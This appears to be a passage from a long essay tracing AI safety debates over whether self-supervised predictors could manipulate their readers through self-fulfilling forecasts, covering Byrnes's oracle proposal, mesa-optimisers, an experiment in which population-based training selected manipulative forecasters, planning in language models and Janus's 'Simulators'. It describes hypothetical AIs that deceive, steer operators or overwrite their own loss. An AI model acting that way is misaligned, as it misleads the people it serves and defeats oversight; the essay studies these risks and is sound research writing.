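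Byrnes thought such a system could not scheme, because scheming would require it both to represent its own operations and to know what they cause in the world. He wanted to prevent the first by keeping the record of the system's own workings apart from its model of the world. One commenter had considered preventing the second by cleaning the data, but was pessimistic after working for a company that sold insights about advertising. The company had met the legal standard for anonymous data but could still narrow a customer's identity down to about three people.

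The main objection was that nobody knew how to build a predictor that stays unaware of itself. Anything that predicts the world well benefits from knowing that it is part of the world, and a commenter thought that at least two of Byrnes's three examples could well become self-aware. Byrnes accepted that he had been wrong about the third, an ideal Solomonoff predictor.

Another commenter doubted that a system would be safe just because it didn't know about itself. The commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security flaw that gives it access to more memory, then finds that certain network requests return zeros, and ends up disabling the internet without knowing that the internet exists. Byrnes had distinguished systems that repeat whatever happened to work, as bacteria do through evolution, from systems that plan ahead. He thought only the second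 kind was unusually dangerous.

The program in the story can do harm because it keeps learning from the results of its actions. A model that stops changing after training on fixed data cannot learn this way, however much it knows about itself. Byrnes's next proposal relied on keeping the model fixed after training and dropped the requirement of self-unawareness as unnecessary. He had also come to think that this requirement might make the system worse at modelling the world, since knowing how one came to believe something is helpful.

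### All cake and no cherry

Byrnes published *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* on 7 August. He started from LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which self-supervised learning is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. LeCun gave self-supervised learning the largest part because predicting hidden parts of the data gives a system far more feedback than rewards do. As further evidence, Byrnes noted that babies understand a good deal before they can control their hands, and that some children who start talking late speak in full sentences almost at once, which suggests that they learned mainly by listening.

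He wanted to know what would follow if people built AGI through self-supervised learning alone. He thought this could happen by enlarging GPT-2's type of network to "some ridiculous size", but he expected it to come from a new design that worked more like the brain.

One of Byrnes's three general observations about the safety of such a system was that training shapes a model of the world but not a way of acting on the world. Reinforcement learning improves both together, but the developers of a predictor can decide after training how people will get answers from it.

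Byrnes also noted that self-supervised learning doesn't require people to reward answers. To train a question-answerer by reinforcement learning, people must judge its answers to questions they may not be able to answer themselves, and the system may learn to exploit their mistakes. In self-supervised learning, the model's predictions are checked against the hidden data instead. Someone still has to build an interface to get useful answers from the model, which Byrnes thought was hard but probably easier than rewarding the right answers.

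Finally, a system that learns from human writing picks up useful knowledge. It learns human language and how words relate to the world, which Yudkowsky had thought a predictor like the one in AIXI would lack. It also learns what people ordinarily want. If someone asks how a human might cure Alzheimer's disease, the most likely answers are cures that people would accept.

Byrnes then gave four constraints under which he believed the system would not plan towards effects in the real world:

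1. It only answers questions.
2. The questions concern a world without AGI, for example how someone in such a world might design a better solar cell. This avoids the self-confirming predictions that Armstrong had described.
3. The developers choose all the training data and their order in advance, and stop the model from changing once training ends. It cannot ask for more data, put follow-up questions or run simulations.
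4. People get answers by way of its ordinary task of filling in hidden data, and do not build a new interface to its insides.

The third constraint supports his argument that a predictor gains nothing by seeking easier data, because gradient descent looks backwards. Write θ for the model's weights, x₁, x₂ and so on for the items of data, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of each adjustment. Training repeats the step

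θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ).

The gradient ∇ℓ depends only on the current item, xₜ, and the developers have already chosen xₜ₊₁. Byrnes did, however, expect the model to use every clue to the current item. If a computer took longer to read a 1 than a 0, and the model could measure the difference, it would use the timing to guess the hidden data. He considered this harmless and easy to fix with ordinary computer security.

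The constraints apply to the users as much as to the machine. Anyone who puts the model in a loop and carries out its answers breaks the first constraint. The third rules out most of the choices that Gwern thought would make agents more intelligent, such as picking what to study and trying things out. Byrnes listed as an open question whether his system would be powerful enough. He answered the economic objection the same day in a companion post, *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research* (Byrnes, 2019). He argued that people will always have incentives to build more powerful and less safe systems, so the world must solve that coordination problem whichever kind of AI comes first.

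### Getting out more than people put in

A commenter on the August proposal doubted that the oracle would know anything new, arguing that a model trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would report what people have said about curing it. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that training rewards a model for understanding more than the people who wrote its training text. If a journal article reports that a treated cell "appeared to be ____" under the microscope, a model that understands biology better than any biologist will fill in the blank more accurately. People could then ask the model about an experiment that nobody has done.

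The commenter granted this but thought it missed the difficulty. A model may understand the cure and still not write it down, because its task is to produce the most likely continuation of the text, which for a question about Alzheimer's disease is what a human author would write. Where human writing is unreliable, a better predictor will reproduce the unreliability. Byrnes agreed that this was a hard, open problem. One of his ideas was to put a special marker in the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, and the same marker in front of each question. Later that year, OpenAI tried a different way of changing what a model writes, when it adjusted GPT-2 using people's preferences between its outputs.

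The commenter also worried about search, arguing that a system can't find an unknown cure by association alone and has to work through many possibilities. A deep search may find something terrible that still meets the description, and the common sense that comes with human language offers less protection against this. Byrnes replied that searching is not dangerous in itself and that developers could use a search method they understood. He thought the search would be part of learning to predict.

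Byrnes later changed his mind about that. In a note at the top of the August post, he now says that he is no longer excited about the approach, and he explained why in 2021. He thought GPT-3 could produce the kind of answers that just come to mind. But he compared solving a hard problem to playing a video game, where each step opens up further steps, there are only occasional hints of progress, and the player finds out at the end whether the strategy worked. To get good at this, a system has to try things and learn which approaches work, and Byrnes concluded that it needs reinforcement learning. He thought an oracle made by prediction alone would probably not be good enough to help solve the alignment problem, or to persuade the world to do without anything more powerful.

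He held this view loosely, and reported that someone had recently tried to talk him out of it and left him mostly confused. His reason concerned the oracle's capabilities, and he had come close to saying that pure prediction would not lead to powerful AI. He had begun to doubt the oracle's safety much earlier, because of a problem he described within two weeks of making the proposal.

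## 2019: the dispute over whether a trained predictor would manipulate its readers

Byrnes's August proposal required developers to choose all the training data in advance. Thirteen days later, on 20 August 2019, he described in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* how, if they did not, a system trained only to fill in hidden data could begin to choose its answers for their effects on what it would see next. He thought developers would almost certainly train such systems interactively at some point, because it would be useful. He assumed they would use a known method such as gradient descent, and set aside the case where they searched over many training methods, which he expected to be worse.

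### Pyrite or hematite

Byrnes imagined people using a future system to help design a solar cell. They ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then train it on journal articles about the material in its completion so that it can answer more detailed questions later. In his example, articles about pyrite tend to be weird and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear and sensible.

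Predicting one word well often requires guessing later words. After "I bought", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on what comes next. So Byrnes pictured a system that considers several possible continuations of a text and chooses the most coherent one. A continuation in which it answers "pyrite" leads to a baffling article, which makes that continuation less coherent. The system therefore answers "hematite", partly because of what that answer will lead to.

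A commenter called interstice replied that a system with consistent probabilities would not do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4. Any of 500 equally likely articles might follow "pyrite", and only one could follow "hematite". Then

P("pyrite" and one particular article) = 0.6/500 = 0.0012

P("hematite" and its article) = 0.4.

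A program that searches for the single most probable text will choose hematite. But the 500 pyrite texts together have a probability of 0.6, so a program that samples will answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, however strange the articles are. Models like GPT-2 suit sampling because they give each token a probability based only on the text so far. If the model later trains on a confusing pyrite article, gradient descent corrects the weights that predicted the article badly but leaves alone the weights that produced "pyrite", provided that word was easy to predict.

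Byrnes accepted the point and added a note to his post. He still doubted that real systems would have consistent probabilities. People commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and he assumed advanced AI would make similar mistakes unless its designers took care to prevent them.

Byrnes restated the danger in terms of causes. A system might believe that x (the answer "pyrite") is likely and y (a strange article) is unlikely, and then learn that x causes y. It should raise its estimate of y, but it might lower its estimate of x instead. He expected a system to revise the right belief more often than chance would, but he saw no way to guarantee it. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), agreed that a system that reasons as it goes may find an inconsistency in its beliefs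 without knowing how to repair it.

This claim is much weaker than the original. Byrnes suspected that such errors could end in catastrophe, but he kept changing his mind about what they would push the system towards. His best guess was that they would push it towards later text that it considers typical. Occasional errors would bias its answers, but they would not be enough on their own to turn that bias into a plan.

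### What gradient descent rewards

In Byrnes's other example, a system completing "Today, the EU passed a law" has come to believe that somebody is watching its output. If it wrote that it was trapped in a computer and needed zeros as input, the watcher might supply a long run of zeros, which is very easy to predict. The plea is an unlikely continuation, but accurate predictions of the zeros might make up for the error.

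According to interstice, gradient descent would train this habit away. Suppose the next word in the file is "about" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. If the model moves half of that probability to the plea, the loss on this word rises by log 2, or 0.69. Suppose also that the plea would work and save 2 units of loss on each of the next 100 tokens. A system that minimised its total loss would still move the probability to the plea. But gradient descent treats the later text as fixed, so it corrects the 0.69 increase without counting the 200 units saved.

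A few months earlier interstice had argued the opposite. *Predictors as Agents* describes a system that predicts the signal from a video camera in an AI laboratory whose staff consult its predictions. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it instead forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either forecast would come true because the staff had seen it, and interstice originally concluded that the system would choose the one that made the future simplest to predict. It might even find a speech that drives listeners to do something terrible but highly predictable.

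A note now at the top of that post withdraws the argument. If the system gives the quarrel a probability of 0.7 and the reconciliation 0.3, samples one of them, and announces it, quarrels follow 70% of the time and reconciliations 30%. The probabilities already match the outcomes, so training doesn't change them, even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail. It only improves the predictor's model of each future.

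Demski reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Partial Agency*. Some of a network's weights might answer one question slightly worse in a way that makes the next question very easy. Gradient descent then strengthens whichever weights give the easy answer, which may not be the weights that made it easy. The manipulating weights take the whole loss on the first question but share the gain on the second with other weights, which Demski called parasites. Weights that answer the first question without manipulation do better on it and can eventually take over. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits an action with later rewards, so it can reinforce manipulation. Demski called these ideas "very rough intuitions" and asked whether anyone could make the argument formal.

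Byrnes had used the gradient argument himself earlier in the month. He now objected that a system also learns abstractions, such as what kind of text it is reading, and interstice answered that this changes nothing, because gradient descent discourages any abstraction that makes next-token prediction worse. Byrnes then argued that manipulation could arise as a by-product of habits that training rewards. Recognising that a commercial break has begun helps a television viewer predict the next frame, but it is also a prediction about the next few minutes. A system that looks for patterns everywhere might likewise notice that it resembles the AI systems it has read about and infer, without any reward for doing so, that its answers affect its inputs.

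If a model acted on that inference during training and predicted the next token worse as a result, gradient descent would still correct it, as interstice had argued. That is weaker evidence of what a model will do with the same knowledge after training, in situations that training never included.

Byrnes suggested several ways to cut the link between answers and later inputs. Developers could restore the network's earlier state after each answer, or insert a new-file marker between an answer and the text that depends on it and clear the short-term memory there. They could also complete the training in an isolated bunker. He had no good way to stop a system from working out by abstract reasoning that its answers have effects, and this problem worried him most.

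One commenter doubted that forecasts should ignore their own effects, since "You aren't going to think about ice cream" becomes false as soon as somebody reads it. Byrnes replied that he preferred to accept such awkward forecasts. He argued that a system that picks its words for their effects is an agent, even if its only goal is to answer the question, and that it might count rewiring the operator's brain as an answer.

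### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Demski turned the dispute into a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine that predicts everything, and the characters argue about whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer reasons that an answer is not really separate from the event it forecasts, so the probability of the event given the answer is the probability of an event given itself, which is 1. By this reasoning, any forecast looks certain once the machine takes it as given.

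Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine cannot take its forecast as given, because it has not made the forecast yet. He compared it with a stock analyst who believes that Acme's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it will make investors sell, and looks for one that will still be true after people read it. Maxwell thought that a predictor would not perform this extra check unless someone added it.

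Maxwell called a predictor a dualist if it handles data about itself like any other data. If such a predictor tried to simulate itself in detail, the simulation would contain another simulation, and so on until the predictor ran out of computing power. This would be wasteful but not necessarily dangerous. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain how a dualist predictor might go wrong.

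Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, thought that training would not produce a dualist. He argued that if the data contain enough information about the predictor, it has to form a model of itself. A dualist would then hold the same information twice, once in the machinery it predicts with and once in its model of the world. Because training favours simple models, he expected it to produce one that used the same machinery for both. Maxwell objected that this was like expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code especially well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that GPT-2's way of predicting is determined by training, with no separate hand-written part.

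The participants did not reach agreement. Hubinger's argument depends on how strongly training favours simplicity in this respect, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Even if he was right, a predictor that recognises itself would manipulate its readers only if it also chose its forecasts for the effects they would have.

In a more productive exchange, Lukas Finnveden argued that training would favour a model that could find self-confirming forecasts, since its predictions would come true. Maxwell disagreed, and after several rounds they realised they had pictured different kinds of training. Maxwell had in mind training on a stored set of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden was thinking of a machine that forecasts the future, waits, and learns from what happens. Finnveden added that someone could set up the second kind and mistake it for ordinary learning from data, when it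 was closer to reinforcement learning.

Vanessa Kosoy then gave a simple model of what can happen in the second case. A forecaster announces either A or B by sampling from its own probabilities. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1%. When it announces B, B always happens. The forecaster estimates how often each outcome occurs as if its announcements had no effect. Because A happens slightly less often than the forecaster announces it, the estimate for A keeps falling, and eventually the forecaster always announces B. If the developers refitted the probabilities every week to that week's average outcomes, a forecaster that initially gave A a 70% probability would give it about 26% after 100 weeks.

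This qualifies interstice's retraction. In the example of Alice and Bob, neither forecast ever failed, so the proportions did not change. If one forecast fails slightly more often, interactive training shifts them towards the other, which is also the more predictable. This happens without any part of the forecaster comparing the two futures or preferring either. Demski described a similar effect with a person who tends to do whatever a predictor says they will do. The predictor learns the person's habits, the person becomes more regular, and the two settle into a pattern that neither chose.

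Maxwell described more ways a predictor could produce self-fulfilling prophecies in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. One uses beam search, which generates text by keeping a fixed number of partial continuations and dropping the least probable. Suppose a predictor writes a story in which an important person consults another machine that has always been right. The search starts with a million versions, each with a different forecast from that machine. Versions in which the forecast turns out false look implausible, so the search drops them and leaves only self-fulfilling prophecies. This can happen even if the predictor has no representation of itself, as long as it treats some machine as never wrong. As with the pyrite, the problem comes from searching for a plausible whole text. As a remedy, Maxwell proposed asking what would happen if people ignored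 all such predictions, which is close to Armstrong's counterfactual oracle.

### Inner optimisers

The arguments about gradient descent concern what training rewards. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (June 2019), Hubinger and four co-authors had considered instead what kind of model training might find. Training searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If planning helps with the task, the search may find weights that implement a planner. Hubinger and his co-authors called such a planner a mesa-optimiser, and others call it an inner optimiser.

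An inner optimiser's goal can differ from the goal of the training. The standard comparison is evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly plan for other things. An inner optimiser only has to do well in the cases that training covers. Christiano had argued that an ideal predictor would contain planners that predict well while they wait for a chance to pursue their own goals, and Hubinger and his co-authors thought that ordinary training might produce such a planner.

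Demski pointed out that inner optimisers also weaken his argument about parasites. An inner optimiser is a single structure, so the part that makes a sacrifice on one question can also benefit on the next, and other parts of the network cannot easily share the gain. He added that an inner optimiser need not manipulate its training data and might never have the opportunity. A model like GPT-2 is trained on fixed data, which it cannot manipulate, so if a scheming planner appears in it, the planner did not arise from a reward for making the data easier.

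Commenters on Demski's post discussed what goal a trained predictor might have. Wei Dai imagined a model whose goal is a low number in the part of memory that stores the loss. It would answer well until it was capable enough to overwrite the number. Hubinger said he would be very surprised by such a goal, because the model would need a detailed understanding of the computer it runs on. He expected simpler goals, just as evolution gave people an aversion to pain and no direct desire to spread their DNA. Dai replied that simple goals would do worse on varied data, so enough training might still replace them.

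Byrnes suggested that even a good goal could change after training. A system that aims to give accurate answers may later learn where in memory the correct answers are stored. Accurate answers always match the stored ones, so the system associates the two, and its goal could shift from being accurate to matching what is stored.

Hubinger hoped for a myopic system, one that considers only how best to answer the present question. Demski thought that learning from examples tends to favour such systems, because it scores each answer separately. *Open Problems with Myopia* later distinguished myopic training, which rewards each answer by itself, from myopic cognition, in which the model cares only about the present answer. A model with myopic cognition should have no use for deception, which means giving up some reward now for more later. The distinction limits Hubinger's hope because myopic training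 might still produce a model with distant goals that answers each question well for the sake of those goals.

### How the training setup changes the answer

Much of the disagreement in 2019 came from people having different training procedures in mind:

| Training | Does a model gain by making later data easier? | How it might still steer people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, gradient descent | No, the data cannot change | An inner optimiser; a search for the most probable whole text |
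| Interactive, gradient descent | It gets no direct credit | Also, slow drift towards forecasts that confirm themselves |
| Interactive, with an outer search that keeps the best models | Yes, such models score better and survive | Also, direct selection for steering |

Finnveden and Maxwell disagreed until they noticed that they were discussing different cases, one of them the first row of the table and the other the second. Byrnes had ruled out the third row, a search over training methods, at the start, but that is where experimenters found the clearest effect.

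Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested small learners. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast of each is 0, but if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a program that always forecasts 0 has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A program that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25, because its influence removes the first number's error of 1 and its bias adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the second's.

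Plain gradient descent passed the test. At each step it moves the second forecast back towards 0, and the forecast isn't rewarded for making the next number easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learners. Many copies train at once, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. It also makes small random changes to the new copies' settings. A copy that happens to forecast above 0.5 has a lower loss, so it spreads. This addition could make the failure rate high, even though the loss function was the same.

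In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It should always defect, because it is supposed to maximise only its immediate reward. But cooperating now increases its reward on the next round, and some learners cooperated as a result. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes cooperated too, even without an outer search.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. Recommenders tuned by the outer search changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more, and even at the same accuracy, the changes were larger. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations affect users, it can show only that the outer search strengthens the effect. They proposed repeatedly moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has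 caused. This worked in the two simple tests but failed on the news site.

These results support interstice and Demski on plain gradient descent, but they also show that adding an outer search can be enough to produce manipulation. In the first test, the outer search found the manipulative forecast even though the learner has only two numbers to adjust and cannot plan. A company creates the same incentive when it tries several versions of a model on real users and keeps the most popular one, but language-model developers do not create it when they compare training runs on a fixed set of held-out text.

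### Do language models plan ahead?

Byrnes asked his readers to find out whether the effect he described occurs in modern language models, and under exactly what conditions. No one in that discussion ran the experiment. A later commenter tested GPT-3 with his example of "a" and "an" and reported that it probably looks ahead. Researchers have since looked for planning inside the models.

A common method is to train a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to predict what it will write later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is weak evidence of planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and nobody would say that the model plans. They require that something inside the model represent a later word and cause the model to write it, which they call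 forward planning. The same representation must also lead the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which they call backward planning.

Their simplest test asks a model to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model has to expect "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them got at least 80% of the "a" cases right. The smallest two always chose "a", the middle two did better, and only the 14-billion model also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Inside the models they found features, or patterns of activity, that stand for words such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at "an", and multiplying their activity by five made the models much better at it. Both changes had almost no effect on "a", the more common word.

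Hanna and Ameisen recount a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line, and when the researchers altered it, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that the model had prepared two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". A model that improvised would instead write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

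Later studies disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, by mechanisms resembling Haiku's. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time. The models often chose a rhyme in advance but did not shape the rest of the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen found some planning of both kinds when they pushed the models towards a chosen word in prose, and more of it in the larger models.

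Part of the disagreement may come from the studies counting different things. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places that determine it. To find the places that determine it, researchers copy in the activity from a run with a different rhyme and check whether the output changes to match. A model can have many places where a probe can read the rhyme but few that determine it.

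These results count against a comment Demski made in 2019. He said that a system that learns only the probability of the next token gains no information by looking ahead, though he allowed for exceptions. But the probability of "an" is the total probability of the continuations that need it. If a model gives "accountant" 0.6, "auditor" 0.15 and "bookkeeper" 0.25, then "an" should get 0.75. Considering the later word helps predict the present one, so log loss on fixed data directly rewards doing so.

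When a model writes rhyming verse, it chooses some words partly to make room for later ones. Human poets do this too, so a model that predicts their lines well will reproduce the habit. It can learn to do so without ever gaining from making later text easier to predict. The same holds for the chess networks that predicted strong players more accurately by calculating ahead.

To manipulate somebody, a model would also have to represent how a reader will react and prefer some words because of that reaction. The rhyme experiments don't test this, because the model plans only for its own text. They do show that a language model's expectations about later text can change what it writes now, which is one of Byrnes's ingredients. It is unclear how much of this comes from prediction alone, because Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further after the predictive stage, and the main Qwen-3 experiments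 used models that had also been trained to follow instructions. Planning was weak in small models but grew with size, so the results from small models are limited evidence about larger ones.

A direct test of the solar cell example would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could train a model on documents in which each answer determines the article that follows, keep the frequency of each answer fixed, and make the articles for some answers much harder to predict. A model that samples its answers will give each one as often as it appears in the training documents if interstice is right, and will drift towards answers whose articles are easier to predict if Byrnes is right. The rhyme and grammar experiments did not vary how predictable the text after an answer was.

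## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the charge that safety research had overlooked language models

The 2019 disputes about language models took place in forum threads with a handful of participants. Many more people became interested after May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it, like GPT-2, to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text.

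GPT-3 surprised people with how much it could do without further training. If someone types "bread: pain; milk: lait; apple:", the model adds "pomme", because such a list usually continues with the French word. Given other openings, it wrote stories, computer code and one side of an interview. This was strong evidence against the no-route claim, at least for anyone who had thought prediction would contribute little to general ability.

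Safety writers had no ready way to describe a system like GPT-3. One forum user, who did not follow the field closely, asked whether any work on AI alignment was relevant to it. To this user, the research seemed to be about an AI's goals, its utility function and how to stop it from talking its way out of a box, whereas GPT-3 was a huge model for predicting text.

### Janus's charge

In September 2022 a writer using the pseudonym Janus, who had been working at the AI safety company Conjecture, made this complaint at length in the essay *Simulators*. Safety writers had been asking what an arbitrarily capable goal-seeking system would do since before reinforcement learning became popular. Janus thought that "surprisingly little conceptual attention" had gone to the matching question about self-supervised learning, which is what a predictive model would be like if its loss kept falling.

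Text records arithmetic, arguments, plans and people's mistakes, and a model has to predict all of them to keep lowering its loss. With a low enough loss, it could converse in the manner of anyone who had left enough writing. Janus allowed that this might not happen, because some of the necessary predictions might be too hard for current kinds of networks to learn, or the text might contain too little information to make them.

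Some of Janus's examples come from machine learning research outside the safety field. "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", a 2016 paper by Google researchers, justified better language models by the improvements they brought to speech recognition and translation. The earliest discussion of the question that Janus knew of was Gurkenglas's short post about GPT-2. Byrnes's proposals followed within months and examined both the design and its dangers in much more depth, so 2019 produced more than one post on the subject, but not many.

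Janus thought there had been good reasons to focus on agents. The theoretical reasons to consider agents dangerous still held, reinforcement learning had looked like the way to AGI, and people would probably build agents because they are useful. Older ideas such as inner optimisers and myopia also remained useful for thinking about GPT, Janus's term for any network of this type that predicts the next token. But the field's names for kinds of AI did not fit GPT. The word "agent" immediately suggests what a more powerful agent would do, and Janus thought the lack of a similar word for powerful predictors made them harder to think about and discuss.

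### Agent, oracle, tool and genie

GPT-3 is distinct from the agents that appear in its text. People who call it an agent can point to text in which it plans. Given the start of a story about a smuggler with a dangerous cargo, it works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. But the planner is the smuggler, a character who disappears when the scene changes, and the model can just as easily write the customs officer who catches him. If a story has been leading up to the ruin of an arrogant villain, the model writes that ruin, because such stories usually end that way. By contrast, in the systems that safety writers had in mind, training shapes one agent, and the trained system is that agent.

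Janus traced the difference to the training data and the loss. The text comes from many people with conflicting aims, who often pursue them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a date, are not steps in anyone's plan. When the next word is uncertain, log loss rewards a model for spreading its probability over several words, whereas a utility maximiser gains nothing by acting more randomly when it is unsure. Janus therefore proposed the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can imitate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to its own. It adapts the older orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

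Janus thought it would be very surprising if GPT-3 tried to get easier text to predict, improve itself or avoid being switched off. An agent whose only goal was accurate prediction would try to do all three, since instrumental convergence applies to nearly any goal. Janus relied on the reason Byrnes and interstice had given about fixed data, and restricted the claim to models that contain no inner optimiser with a different goal.

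Janus did not conclude from any of this that such models are harmless. If a character in the text plans something terrible and somebody carries out the plan, the result is the same whether or not the network has goals.

The oracle comparison fails for a different reason. Janus took an oracle to be a system trained to give true answers, while GPT-3 was trained to predict text, including text in which people make mistakes or leave a question unanswered.

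Janus thought machine learning researchers were more prone to this mistake than safety researchers, because they had inherited tests in which each question has one correct answer. Such a test measures only how the model performs with one particular prompt. Other researchers later raised GPT-3's scores by changing only the prompt. Writing it as Python code raised the model's accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, and reordering the examples in a prompt improved accuracy on some benchmarks by up to 30%. Forum users had argued about whether GPT-2 could sort a list, and the sorting result shows that their attempts could have settled little. Another early user, the blogger nostalgebraist, compared OpenAI's method of testing GPT-3 to giving an alien genius an IQ test while it was drunk and playing eight games of chess.

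Thinking of GPT-3 as an oracle also makes it easy to overlook that each output can become part of the next input, which lets the model work on something over many steps. Someone with this view might ask for the solution to the alignment problem as people will write it up 2,000 years from now. Janus thought this a poor use of a model with limited ability, since a finished article presents its conclusions in an order that is unlikely to suit someone still working them out. Janus thought it better to have the model predict a person who is thinking the problem through.

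The criticism applies to the oracles discussed from 2008 to 2014, whose designers were supposed to give them the goal of answering well, but not to the sequence predictor that Armstrong described in 2019, which only had to forecast the next observation. So safety writers had already distinguished prediction from truthful answering, though they had not applied the distinction to a model of human writing.

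Janus argued more briefly that GPT-3 is not a tool, because a tool is a system for one particular task and nobody trained GPT-3 for any particular task, although it can help to draft an essay. This is a weak objection to Karnofsky, whose tool was general. A better objection is that his tool calculates which options score highest on something the user cares about, while GPT-3 calculates only which words are likely to come next. A user who wants ranked options from GPT-3 has to hope that a text containing well-ranked options is the likely continuation.

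Janus thought that InstructGPT and Codex, two of OpenAI's later models, came close to Bostrom's genie, but that following instructions was only one of the many patterns in human writing. The argument works for base models but is less convincing for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further specifically to follow instructions.

Of the older categories, imitation came closest to describing language models. Researchers call training a system to copy a demonstrator "behaviour cloning", which suggests that the system can't outperform the demonstrator. Janus's counterexample was the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learned from random behaviour and still achieved some of the best results in reinforcement learning from stored data. Its training sequences include how well each attempt turned out, so a user can ask it to continue an attempt labelled as successful.

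### The simulator and its critics

Janus's own term for GPT was "simulator". Janus compared GPT to the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and the characters and other processes in its text, which Janus called simulacra, to the patterns that move across the grid. A student's hand moves according to the laws of physics, but a failed exam doesn't show that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. Similarly, one bad answer from GPT shows only that one text led to a bad answer when GPT continued it.

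The claim covers only models whose training scores their predictions directly against real data. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, one network, the generator, makes pictures, and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Janus mentioned such a system that draws anime characters and always hides their hands, because hands are hard to draw. The generator determines which pictures the second network will judge, so it can make its own task easier by avoiding difficult subjects. A next-token predictor cannot do this in training, because the stored text fixes the subject.

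The essay became popular on LessWrong, where readers later reviewed it. One reviewer thought its central thesis was wrong, because a model can predict text without simulating whatever produced it. The reviewer's best example involves a hash function, which turns a text into a short string that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page gives the string first and then the original text. The writer started with the text, but a predictor reads the string first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Simulating the writer would not help, so the lowest possible loss requires abilities that no writer had.

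The reviewer also compared a language model to an actor. An actor playing a general thinks about the historical period and which scenes will be difficult, while the general would think about neither. The reviewer said readers had drawn several mistaken conclusions from the essay, such as that language models could never outperform people because they only simulate people, or that making them larger was safe because it would only make the imitation more faithful. The second conclusion is a version of the no-harm claim.

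Defenders replied that the simulation takes place in the text, not inside the network. A program repeatedly samples a token and appends it, and the network supplies the rule for each step. This doesn't require the network to contain a small model of a brain. The reviewer asked what such a weak claim could predict, since it would fit almost any system that works in steps, including the chess and Go program AlphaZero. A defender answered that if you give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it will not continue like Carlsen. The chess networks Maia and Leela differ in the same way.

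The reviewer preferred to explain GPT's behaviour by its narrow training signal, which scores one token at a time. Another reader pointed out that the signal is not quite so narrow. Attention lets later positions use calculations made at earlier ones, so when the model predicts a late token badly, gradient descent adjusts those earlier calculations too, as Janus had mentioned in a footnote. A model can therefore learn to prepare material early in a text for use later, which is consistent with the experiments on rhyme.

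"Simulator" is a good description of what happens when a program samples text from a base model, but a poor one of how the network arrives at each prediction, about which Janus had offered no evidence. One defender would have preferred to say that GPT currently produces simulations, because "is a simulator" implies that it could never turn out to be anything else. A critic who disliked talk of simulacra altogether still credited Janus's essay with identifying "the huge miss of earlier speculation about oracles and agents". Janus later described the essay's contents as mostly obvious and uncontroversial.

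### Counting the research of 2018 and 2019

Two surveys from the period allow a check on how much attention language models received. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public work on alignment and links to over 300 articles. Its main part runs to about 8,300 words. Take every sentence or list entry there that concerns a language model or self-supervised learning. Leave out instructions in ordinary language to other kinds of system, and the use of machine translation methods to solve mathematics problems. Four items remain:

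- a list entry of 11 words on learning people's preferences for natural language;
- a remark in brackets that self-confirming predictions affect self-supervised learning as well as oracles;
- an aside that GPT-2 might already be learning from human culture, which would make a sudden jump from that kind of learning less likely;
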